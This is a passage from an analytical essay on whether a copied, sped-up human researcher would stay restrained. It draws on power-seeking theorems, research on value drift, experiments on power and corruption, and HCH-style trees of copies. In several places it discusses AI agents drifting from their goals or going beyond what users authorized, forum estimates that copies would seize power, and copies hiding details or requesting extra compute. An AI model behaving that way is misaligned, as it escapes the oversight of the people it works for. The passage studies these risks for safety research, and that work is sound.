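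The result depends on how far-sighted the agent is. When γ = 0 and the rewards are independent random numbers, the agent compares only the next two states, so a path that leads to more options later is no more likely to be the better choice. The theorem about ending up in larger sets of final states covers γ = 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Mortality is one reason people discount the future, so removing it moves the chemist toward γ = 1, though she may still be impatient for other reasons.

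The theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in finite models where they can see everything relevant, so they don't cover a chemist who takes the first satisfactory plan. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they don't prove it. "Most reward functions" also includes many goals that no person has, such as valuing a particular arrangement of dust above everything else. A decent upbringing doesn't produce random values, so the chemist could easily belong to the minority for whom the powerful option is wrong. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward.

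Even for ideal agents, the action that leads to more power is not always the best one. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two actions. One leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

Seeking power in this sense includes a lot of harmless behaviour. Learning statistics, saving money and maintaining the equipment all give the chemist more options. Her coworkers would worry about her gaining power over them, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes it away from others. So the theorems support the direction of the lifespan calculation, in which a longer horizon makes general-purpose means more useful, but we can't infer from them whether she would use unacceptable methods to get those means.

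### Whether endless time dulls ambition

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a long enough life would leave a person with nothing she wanted to do. In *The Makropulos case* (1973) he discusses a singer in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses more of the elixir and dies.

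Williams argued that this wasn't just her bad luck. He thought people have a reason to go on living because they have categorical desires, which are desires that don't depend on assuming they will be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child. A person with a settled character has a limited number of these, and given enough time she will satisfy them or lose interest. She could acquire new ones by becoming a different sort of person, but then it is doubtful whether the long life gives the original person anything she wanted.

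If the chemist's character stays fixed, she eventually stops caring about catalysts and loses her ambition. If she keeps finding new aims, her values have drifted, and she may have lost her decency along with her taste for chemistry. Boredom isn't obviously safe either, since Čapek's singer has no great schemes but also doesn't care much about other people.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams had overlooked the difference between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain once to prove that you can is self-exhausting, while good food and music are repeatable, and people can enjoy them indefinitely if they leave enough time in between. In "Immortality without Boredom" (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew on psychology to distinguish boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom, which affects nearly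 everything a person does. They argued that repetition can cause situational boredom, but that there is little reason to think it causes habitual boredom, which is the kind that ruins the singer's life.

Tsuruta concludes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that an immortal life can be desirable. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, in which a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is sensible advice for someone offered immortality, but it is less reassuring when a laboratory chooses whom to emulate. The laboratory might look for exactly those people, and a researcher whose curiosity never runs out would be an obvious candidate.

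The debate is about whether an endless life would be good for the person living it, so it bears on ambition only indirectly. If Fischer is right, the chemist may remain content for ten thousand years without becoming dangerous, since she doesn't have to take over anything to have another good dinner or another small problem to solve. Removing both fatigue and death also creates a problem, because Williams's argument applies only to a mind that can be bored. If perfect endurance means that the chemist never gets bored, removing her fatigue also removes the boredom that was supposed to limit her ambition once she stopped dying.

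### Old minds that keep their posts

A different limit is inflexibility, which makes Hanson's ems retire after a few subjective centuries. He thinks experience itself causes this, because brains, like other complex systems, adapt to the particular environments they have worked in. Lemire (2015) restates the idea as a law covering all software, including advanced intelligences, and gives the example of a program modified so often that programmers have to throw it away.

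The evidence from ordinary working lives is more encouraging. *Cognitive Aging Not a Barrier to Working Longer*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes meta-analyses that find practically no correlation between age and productivity. Older workers learn new things more slowly but make up for it with what they already know. A pharmacist, for example, needs quick learning most at pharmacy school and early in her career. These studies don't refute Hanson, because they cover careers of ordinary length rather than 300 years of work. An emulation that didn't age biologically would presumably avoid some of the decline that people suffer, but not the part that comes from experience.

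Inflexibility would shorten the chemist's useful career, but it would still be long enough to make gathering means worthwhile. If she is productive for 300 years, gathering means for the first 30 gives her 540 units instead of 300. Hanson also expects that as ems age, they will prefer peace to excitement, lie less, commit fewer crimes, and become more trusting, agreeable and conscientious. He is extrapolating well beyond the ages at which anyone has observed these patterns, but if he is right, a very old chemist could be milder than a young one.

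She could still do harm by staying in her field. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, half of them at 61 or younger. They used the wording and subject terms of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive, matched on factors such as the star's age and the journal, year and citations of a key paper. Before the deaths, publication trends in the two groups were similar.

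After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Together, these changes increased output by about 5 percent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. But the non-collaborators' extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They dealt with the subfield's main questions, used more recent ideas, and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Most of their authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

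Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders out on purpose. Only three of the 452 had sat on federal grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, and the effect was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Outsiders also held back where the star's collaborators controlled funding or publication, although some of these differences weren't statistically significant.

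A mild researcher could have this effect without any ambition. An immortal chemist could be polite to every newcomer and still discourage them for centuries by being the person who knows most about catalysts. In the abstract of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues say that stars tend to keep their positions "a bit too long", and a star who never died could keep hers much longer.

But the study doesn't show that the 8.6 percent effect would keep growing over a thousand-year career. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars made little difference. If stars gained more control over a field every year, the deaths of older stars should have had the larger effect. The newcomers also didn't publish more overall, because their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues call the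 effect on welfare ambiguous, since a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared methods. A scientist can also leave a field without dying, much as the Fields medalists did after their prize, so the chemist could move to a new subject every fifty years.

### Keeping the same values for a thousand years

A longer life gives a person's values more time to change. Suppose the chemist has a one in a thousand chance each subjective year of becoming willing to hurt people for a result. Over a forty-year career, the chance is about 4 percent. Over a thousand years it is 63 percent, and at a thousand times normal speed she would live those years in one calendar year.

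That treats every year as a fresh gamble with no way back, which may be the wrong picture. Let d be the distance between her present values and her original ones, and suppose that each year

next year's d = a × d + a random push of typical size σ

If a = 1, nothing pulls her back, and her typical distance after t years is σ√t, which is 6.3σ after 40 years and 32σ after a thousand. If a = 0.9, she loses a tenth of the distance each year, and it settles at σ/√(1 − a²), or about 2.3σ, however long she lives. So it matters most whether anything pulls her back. Friends, colleagues and old promises help pull most people back. A chemist who waits 19 subjective years for a colleague's comments has less of this help, though she could reread her own notes, or agree to have her run end and start again from the original scan.

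*Drift No More?* (2025) uses a model of this general kind for chatbots in long conversations. In its experiments, a chatbot's drift from its user's instructions levelled off, and reminding the chatbot of its goal lowered the level at which the drift settled.

Other experiments give AI agents longer tasks. BioBlue (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose, is the closest to the worry about the chemist. It tested language models on simple control problems that lasted many steps, such as keeping a quantity near a target. The models often succeeded for a while, then drifted into pushing the quantity up without limit. This looks like a mild agent turning into a maximizer just by running for longer.

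Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given, have had more mixed results. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that agents could drift over long tasks when something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put newer agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximize its profits. They mostly held to the goal under similar pressure. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, and could read what those agents had done, they often continued the drift.

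The drift is too consistent across runs to be just bad luck. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that go beyond what their users have authorized, for example by using data or tools they shouldn't. Each agent attempted its tasks four times, and its overall rate of drift hardly varied between attempts. If an agent drifted on a task at least once, it drifted in about 83 to 86 percent of its attempts at that task on average.

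A drifting agent need not be drifting towards anything, however. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In the simplest case,

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

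An archer whose arrows all land a metre to the left has an incoherence of 0, and one whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has an incoherence of 1. In all the tasks and models that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

That counts somewhat against the idea that a long-running mind becomes a single-minded maximizer, since a maximizer with the wrong goal should make the same mistake every time. But incoherence is only the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even while the systematic error gets worse. If the squared bias doubled from 1 to 2 while the variance rose from 1 to 8, incoherence would rise from 50 to 80 percent.

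These experiments are weak evidence about the chemist. A language model in them keeps track of its task mainly through a growing text, and the original instruction can get lost among thousands of later lines. A person forms long-term memories, and an emulation of her would too. An experimenter had also typed in the agents' goals shortly before, while the chemist has been honest since childhood. Some of the tests deliberately pressured the agents to see whether they would give way. Human lives are better evidence, since many people have kept a vow or a research programme going for fifty years, but they last only about a century.

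## Whether people stay restrained when they gain great power

The scenario gives the chemist a lot of power, though she never asked for it. Her million copies put in about 83 times as many researcher-years per calendar year as all the world's researchers do. Companies and governments would soon depend on results that only she fully understands. She would know about important discoveries before anyone else, and she could finish a plan before an outsider had read its first page.

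At first she could easily lose this power, because her hosts own the computers and she has influence only as long as they want her results. But the more they rely on her, the more they lose by switching her off, and in time they may feel that they can't do it. Two of the five restraints on ordinary researchers then weaken together, because she can do more and other people can do less to stop her.

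We can't tell from her record as a decent colleague how she would behave in that position. She earned it among people about as capable as herself, who would have noticed if she lied and could have had her fired. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short reference page, quotes a commenter's pessimistic view that people are friendly largely because it helps them cooperate with others of similar power, and that the friendliness often breaks down when one of them gains much more power.

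People may distrust power for any of three reasons. Power might reveal aims that someone always had but couldn't act on. It might change her aims, as Lord Acton suggested in 1887 when he wrote that power tends to corrupt. Or it might leave her aims unchanged but put her in situations her judgement isn't suited to, so that she does harm while trying to do good.

Each belief calls for a different precaution. If power reveals hidden aims, the laboratory should choose carefully whom it emulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that one researcher in fifty would hurt people to keep great power, and that an interview catches 90 percent of these and passes everyone else. The chance that a researcher who passes is one of them is then

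0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

If only power brings out the trait, the interview can't detect it and the chance stays at 2 percent. Copying makes this risk more serious because either all million copies start with the trait or none do. Among a million different researchers, about 980,000 would lack it and might resist the rest.

If power changes people's aims, an interview can only show that the scientist's aims are good at the start, so the laboratory would also have to limit how much power she holds and for how long. If the problem is instead unfamiliar situations, she would need to encounter them slowly enough to learn, even if her aims never changed.

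### Values outside their familiar range

Wei Dai takes up the concern about unfamiliar situations in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), starting from known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. These systems often behave badly under distributional shift, when circumstances differ from those of their training. Issawiki gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may be dangerous in an office. People can also construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that trick a system into making a mistake. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of such problems, and calls the human counterparts of AI safety problems "human safety problems".

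Dai came to believe that people may behave sensibly only within a small range of circumstances, with limits that are hard to define, and badly nearly everywhere outside it. This is a much stronger claim than the easily accepted one that people behave badly in a few odd situations. If he is right, the chemist's forty years of decency are very weak evidence of how the chemist would behave outside that range.

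Dai worries that even an AI that sincerely tries to help could push people out of the region. It could give them power faster than they develop morally, offer pleasures they can't resist, or come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The chemist could do much of this to herself. She would think of a great many arguments in a thousand years and keep the ones that persuaded her, which wouldn't always be sound.

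In one of Dai's examples, the player of a future computer game discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He has to decide whether he may shut it down, whether it helps to save the game first if he never intends to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies. He can't avoid these questions by leaving the game on forever, because if shutting it down is fine, he is wasting resources that could do good elsewhere.

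The chemist would face nearly the same questions about her own copies on the first day. She would have to decide whether it is acceptable to delete a copy that has finished its task, given that 999,999 others remember almost everything it does. She is kind, but nothing in her upbringing prepared her for this decision, and she would have to make it thousands of times while her supervisors were at lunch.

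In one commenter's restatement of Dai's worry, someone who gained a lot of power, or could think much faster, might be corrupted by it. Or she might become so excited about the technologies she could now develop that she went ahead without thinking seriously about the consequences.

Excitement seems the more likely danger for a decent chemist. Suppose she finds a way to make a soil bacterium that supplies any crop with nitrogen. She sees an end to hunger and wants to release it this season. Nobody knows yet what the extra nitrogen would do to rivers, and she thinks so fast that years will pass for her before she hears her colleagues' doubts. She isn't maximizing anything or hungry for power, but she can act on a good idea before anyone has time to talk her out of it.

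### Intuition and reasoning as checks on each other

The case against Dai starts from the fact that people already live in conditions far from those in which they evolved. Hospitals, for example, have worked out rules that most people can accept for allocating donated kidneys, a decision our ancestors on the savannah never faced. A critic of the comparison with machine learning argued that explicit reasoning has generalized well to environments far outside the ancestral one. Image-recognition systems, by contrast, fail very close to their training data, since the adversarial examples they misclassify tend to be tiny alterations of ordinary pictures. The critic granted that people's quick value judgements would often be horribly wrong in a strange environment, but said that people can notice the strangeness and stop to think.

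Dai accepts part of this. He thinks explicit reasoning may eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But he expects it to be wrong often along the way, and perhaps to succeed only for the small share of people who are especially good at it. The chemist has plenty of time, but too few friends who can keep up with her.

Someone else in the discussion trusted instinct more than reflection. They argued that if a person's grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, she should listen to her gut feeling that mass killing is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it, but he later suggested that intuition and reasoning could act as safety checks on each other. When they disagree, a person feels confused, which is a warning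 to slow down.

How well the chemist's intuition and reasoning protect her depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that she thinks of one bad plan a month, and that intuition and reasoning each catch nine bad plans in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad plan in a hundred gets past both, which is about one every eight years, or a handful in a career. At a thousand times the speed, one would get through every three days. If intuition and reasoning always missed the same plans, one would get through every seven hours at that speed.

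Dai acknowledges that intuition and reasoning sometimes fail together. People reason their way toward what they already want, and either intuition or reasoning can be so confident that it overrules the other. He suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others, and he doubts that the check would hold against anything that searched harder for them. It also isn't clear what someone should do once she is confused. The chemist can usually postpone a catalyst, but if she were confused about releasing an untested vaccine during a pandemic, waiting could kill people.

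### Keeping an emulation somewhere familiar

One possible advantage of an emulation over an ordinary person is that whoever runs her can decide what she encounters. Dai suggests that an emulated human in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company, could be safer than any actual human. She wouldn't face sudden changes that her values can't handle, and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate her.

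He wanted an AI's ultimate goal to refer to such people's reflective equilibrium, the views they would settle on after thinking everything through. Simulating them to learn those views would take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual humans as a means to that goal. If the actual humans became corrupt, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out for itself what the sheltered group would want.

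One objection is that people who live through a situation often understand it better than people who only think about it in comfort. Defenders of the proposal answer that members of the sheltered group can choose to have an experience, when they are ready, if they believe it would improve their judgement. This is a good answer if they choose well. But they might avoid a painful experience because it would hurt them, even if they need it to judge what someone else should have to endure. They might also act differently because they conclude that they are probably living in a simulation.

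The chemist's laboratory could use the idea without the AI by running her in a copy of her home town, with fifty friends at the same speed. She would no longer wait 19 subjective years for someone to read a draft. But her discoveries would still change the world outside. If she decides how people use them, she has power over a world she knows less and less about. If someone else decides, living in the town may keep her decent, but the power belongs to people who live outside it.

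### A billion copies of one American

In a 2023 online discussion about whether AI systems have objectives, a commenter proposed a more extreme version of the chemist's case. Someone uploads a random modern American, runs her at a thousand times normal speed, copies her a billion times and puts the copies to work throughout the economy. Automatic methods make them smarter and more competent every week. After a few years they effectively run the world, and they could seize even more power and remake the world as they liked.

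The commenter is probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. He makes a similar comparison between AI systems and octopuses bred for intelligence when writing elsewhere as kokotajlod.

The comment gives gut estimates of how likely the copies are to seize power and how likely an existential catastrophe is to result. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The comment gives the same two estimates for three other minds: a random human from the past 10,000 years, an intelligent octopus from an alternate Earth, and an artificial neural network. The last column of the table divides the second estimate by the first, assuming that the catastrophe happens only if the copies seize power.

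| Whose copies | They seize power | Existential catastrophe results | Catastrophe, if they seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random modern American | 90% | 15% | 17% |
| A random human from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| An intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% | 77% |
| An artificial neural network | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The commenter expects almost any mind in this position to take over. Minds would differ mainly in what they did afterwards, and a modern American would probably do nothing catastrophic. The commenter bases this on a general impression of history, including conquests, genocides and coups, and milder cases such as gentrification and tobacco companies' efforts to make cigarettes addictive. When one side has all the power, the other usually does badly, and it does worse the more their values differ.

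None of this requires the copies to be maximizers. As kokotajlod points out, humans aren't maximizers either, yet they have wiped out many species, killed or oppressed many groups of other humans and, on his account, killed off the Neanderthals. He adds that human groups compete for influence all the time. So the chemist could remain a mild optimizer and still be dangerous, which counts against the premise that human research is safe because humans are mild optimizers. However, his examples are better evidence about groups than about individuals. People often exterminated species over generations without anyone intending to, and researchers still dispute how large a part modern humans played in the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

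The 90 percent figure doesn't apply to the chemist. She is one person, chosen for her decency, who agreed to her project, while the American could be anyone. A billion of the American's copies at that speed live through a trillion subjective years per calendar year, about 120 times as many as all living humans do. Unlike the chemist, they also get cleverer every week, and they work for companies and governments whether they want to or not. If they rebelled, we couldn't say which of these differences had caused it.

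One participant in the discussion blamed the forced work, arguing that enslaved people who get a chance to take over the world will take it to end their enslavement. They don't need hidden ambition or corruption to do this, and most of us would sympathize. The same participant noted that the weekly improvements might make the copies enjoy their work, in which case they probably wouldn't rebel. The commenter agreed that this was a reason for some optimism, since the copies might become content before they became powerful enough to revolt. A laboratory that wants the chemist to stay restrained should therefore let her refuse tasks and end her run. It should also ask her copies whether they agree, because she signed the agreement without having experienced life as one of a million copies.

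Another participant thought catastrophe unlikely even after a takeover, because whoever took over would give up very little by sparing the existing civilization. He argued that this would take only the barest compassion, and compared refusing to exterminating all the wildlife on Earth to gain a penny. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a mind that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. A maximizer with no concern for people would still want the last billionth, but a mild optimizer would have no use for it.

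To test this, the participant reversed the octopus case by imagining a human whose copies serve a planet of octopuses, and argued that she would surely let them live. The commenter would leave them a planet unless they did something truly abhorrent with it, but doubted that most people would, and saw no reason to expect octopuses to be as tolerant. The commenter added that people throughout history have failed to do many kind things that would have taken little effort, and gave factory farming as the main example. The participant replied that people already pay to preserve wildlife, and that no species would go extinct if any one person could save it for a penny. The commenter then conceded having been a bit too pessimistic.

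Factory farming is a weaker example than it looks, since treating animals well makes food noticeably more expensive. But the copies could show humans mercy without giving up much only once they are secure. Until then, humans could switch them off, so leaving humans in control would be risky, and fear may lead the copies to do things they wouldn't do if they felt safe. Even if they show mercy, they might confine humanity to a reservation under their supervision, where it would survive but might lose most of its future.

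### Giving people power in an experiment

In experiments, psychologists and economists can give people only small amounts of power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had people play games for real money in which a leader alone decided what everyone received. The leader could choose a payout that was good for the group or an antisocial one that earned the leader more but reduced the group's total.

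The first study, with 478 participants, varied how many followers a leader had and how much discretion she had over the payouts. More followers and more discretion each led to more antisocial decisions. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and measured their honesty and testosterone. Honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The most corrupt leaders had a lot of power and high baseline testosterone.

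The early difference between honest and less honest leaders suggests that power reveals what people are like. The later decline looks more like a change in aims, though leaders may have taken more as the game went on simply because they noticed that nobody punished them. More followers and more discretion may also have made the antisocial choice more tempting, so leaders could have given in more often without their aims changing. The testosterone finding is the least secure, because the study measured hormone levels rather than assigning them, and leaders with high levels may have differed in other ways.

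Power may change how someone sees other people. In *Does Power Corrupt?*, David Kipnis (1972) had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could reward and punish the workers through their pay and jobs, while the other half had only persuasion and the authority of their title. Those with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and preferred to keep more distance from them. With 14 students in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the chemist might gradually come to think of everyone outside as a slow subordinate.

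Power doesn't make everyone more selfish. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when they had felt powerful and others to write about an ordinary day. Everyone then took between zero and ten points from a shared pool that could run out. After writing about an ordinary day, people took about 6.5 points on average, however important being moral was to their self-image. After writing about power, those who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and those who cared a lot took about 5.5. These figures suggest that power would make the chemist more restrained, provided the chemist cares a lot about being moral.

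But writing about power differs from having it, and findings from such exercises have not always held up. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had 57 students recall a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33 percent drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 percent of the others. A large replication project called Many Labs 3 (2016) tested one of the paper's claims about power and perspective-taking at about twenty universities and online, and found almost no effect. Bendahan and colleagues' results don't rely on recalled power, since their leaders really did control other people's money.

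Some people also have real freedom from punishment that lasts for years rather than an afternoon. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats at the United Nations in New York ignore parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that diplomats from countries with more corruption ran up significantly more unpaid tickets, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. When the city gained the right to confiscate diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent. So habits brought from home could restrain diplomats completely without any threat of punishment, but most of the misconduct ended only when the city could enforce the rules.

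The chemist's situation is very different from any of these. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' games briefly controlled a few strangers' payouts, then went home with no special power. The experiments could therefore be too reassuring, because nobody was tempted by anything very large, or too alarming, because a person who keeps a stranger's ten dollars in a game may still refuse to hurt him for a million. The leaders also saw the antisocial option listed with its consequences, whereas the chemist with her soil bacterium would not know that she was choosing an antisocial option.

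## Whether a society of copied researchers acts as mildly as its members

Even if power doesn't corrupt any copy of the chemist, a million copies together may do something that none of them would choose. A group doesn't always share the traits of its members, so the copies could fail to be a mild optimizer as a group even if each one is a mild optimizer.

Suppose the copies work in a hierarchy with ten levels. At each level, a careful copy totals the computing power her subordinates have requested and adds a 20 percent reserve. The request that reaches the funder is then 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the computing power the work needs, although every copy has behaved like a sensible manager.

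The inference can also fail because the membership changes. Whoever decides which copies to run again decides what the next population is like, even if no copy ever changes her behavior. This has a broader effect than choosing the best of many results for one project, because it affects everything the selected researchers do afterwards.

Groups can also be milder than their members. Ambitious politicians may form a cautious parliament if each of them can block the others. So we need to know not only what the chemist is like, but also how the copies work together, which ideas spread among them, and which of them get copied again.

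### A tree of short shifts

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is in theory about as mild as a group could be. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a second Hugh, who can consult a third, and so on. If each Hugh can ask several questions, the copies form a tree, and each copy works briefly on one question and then stops.

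Suppose the chemist has one day to say which metal a new catalyst should contain. She can't settle this alone in that time, so she asks one copy which metals split nitrogen at the lower temperature, another which ones survive in the reactor, and a third which ones the plant can afford. The second copy asks one more copy about heat and another about sulphur poisoning. The copy asked about heat looks up some data and answers within the hour. Each copy reports back to whoever asked it, and the chemist compares the three answers she receives and names a metal.

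Each copy has to ask easier questions than the one she received. If she passes on her own question unchanged, the tree of copies grows forever without any work getting done, as a commenter on Christiano's post points out. Thousands of copies in separate branches might also prove the same lemma without knowing it.

Another commenter asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each copy worked for a day and could ask ten questions. It would contain

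1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion copies

and do about three million years of work. A million chemists at a thousand times normal speed could do that much in 27 hours. Christiano guessed that such a tree might, depending on the person, get from no calculus to general relativity, but he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

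Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He also said that a more guarded person makes the tree less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. Nobody in the tree has a career to advance or time to gather influence, so if mild members ever guarantee a mild group, they should do so in HCH.

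### Ideas that spread through the tree

Christiano nevertheless worried, in his post "Universality and consequentialism within HCH", that a large enough tree could contain a search for ways to achieve a goal that none of the copies has. Rohin Shah summarizes the post in the Alignment Newsletter. The worry depends on memetic selection, in which ideas that people repeat more often displace the others. Among 10¹⁰⁰ humans, this selection should be much stronger than the evolution that produced our species, but no real tree could be that large, since the observable universe contains far fewer atoms.

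Shah would have liked a concrete example of how this could happen, and the ten-level tree provides a simple one. Suppose the chemist at the top adds some advice to each of her ten questions, such as "ask for numbers, not opinions", and each copy who reads it has a 20 percent chance of adding it to her own ten questions. On average, the number of readers then doubles at each level, and 2,560 copies read the advice at the bottom. If a catchier wording has a 30 percent chance, the average at the bottom is 65,610. The catchier wording spreads further without anyone comparing the two or deciding which should spread.

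This advice is harmless, but advice can also spread because readers find it flattering or frightening, or because it makes them feel they have a duty to pass it on. After many rounds of rewording, the most common versions will be those that lead readers to act in ways that spread them. Some copies might start asking for more computing power, and others might leave awkward details out of their reports, each believing she is helping. Together they could act like an organization with a plan, even though nobody had made one.

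A commenter on Christiano's post imagined an extreme case in which an answer makes every copy who reads it repeat it. HCH is defined in terms of itself, so more than one set of answers can satisfy the definition if the chain of questions never ends. For example, if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, any answer is consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out. Limiting how much a copy can read would make a manipulative answer harder to write, but a short message may only have to make the copy curious enough to ask for the next one.

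Christiano's proposed remedy has the tree check its own work. Before an answer goes up, some copies look for the best argument that the reasoning behind it is untrustworthy. Other copies then judge three times whether that argument is good enough to reject the answer, and the majority decides. If each judgement fails independently with probability p, the majority fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

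For p = 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million.

The proposal assumes that the checkers can access all the information available to the harmful part of the tree, including why its trick should work. It also has trouble with what the Alignment Newsletter calls the harder case, in which a particular input makes failure very likely. If an argument fools the chemist 90 percent of the time, a majority of three judges lets it through 97 percent of the time, so voting makes failure slightly more likely.

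It is hard to say how large a group would have to be before this became a serious danger. The chemist's million copies live through a billion subjective years per calendar year. The world's population in Roman times, roughly 250 million people, took about four years to live through as many. That is a short time for a new religion or ideology to take hold, which is somewhat reassuring. But people then differed from one another and news travelled slowly, whereas an idea that persuades one copy of the chemist will probably persuade most of the others and can reach them all within minutes.

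### Ten minutes per programmer

Short shifts may make a group much less capable long before it becomes dangerous. Ought, a research nonprofit, tested this with relays of programmers working on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that usually require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left code and notes for the next. The relays solved only a few of the puzzles.

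In a relay of ten-minute shifts, a newcomer who needs eight minutes to understand the notes has two minutes left for new work, so the relay takes five times as long as one person would. If she needs ten minutes or more, the relay never finishes. In an eight-hour shift, the same eight minutes would be less than 2 percent of her time.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports an experiment in which Ought tested whether people can check reasoning when each sees only a small piece of it. Ought's researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some of the arguments for false claims because they found steps in them implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even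 for arguments with only a few steps. HCH's checkers would face a similar task with much longer arguments.

Copies of one person would probably do better than these participants, since the chemist knows her own shorthand and what she tends to leave out. Neither experiment tested for unintended goals, and the groups were too small for such goals to be likely. A group that can't finish a programming puzzle in ten-minute shifts would also struggle to carry out a secret plan. But anyone who needs results will lengthen the shifts and the notes, which makes it easier for ideas to spread.

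### Copying the most productive

In Hanson's society of emulations, employers can copy whoever does a job best, so most of the population descends from a few hundred very productive people. If employers chose 400 people out of 8 billion, they would be picking one in 20 million, which is about 24 bits of selection before any copy starts work.

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust each other more than they trust outsiders and to pool what they learn, so that a copy considering a job can find out how similar jobs went for others. They also share a reputation, because if one copy cheats a client, that client will be wary of the rest. This gives the clan a reason to discipline its members, which favours restraint, at least towards paying clients.

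The chemist's copies all belong to one clan, but they don't stay identical. Suppose one copy in a hundred becomes driven, meaning that she skips her breaks and keeps improving the catalyst after it has met its target. The laboratory counts her as 10 percent more productive than the others. Every subjective year, it makes new copies of everyone in proportion to productivity and keeps the total at a million. If driven copies are more productive by a fraction s, and p is their share of the population, then after n rounds

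pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = (1 + s)ⁿ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The table starts with a share of 1 percent.

| Extra productivity of driven copies | Share after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 59% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 54% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 37% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a thousand times normal speed, fifty rounds take about eighteen days. If the difference in productivity is 10 percent, driven researchers make up most of the population by then, because the laboratory has copied them more than the others, even though no copy has become more driven.

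The biologist George Price gave a general formula for changes of this kind. If z measures how driven each copy is and w is how many copies the laboratory makes of her, the average of z changes in each round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when the more driven copies get copied more, and w̄ is the average of w. Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and children. A perfect copy doesn't differ from her original, so the second term is zero and each generation keeps the full effect of selection.

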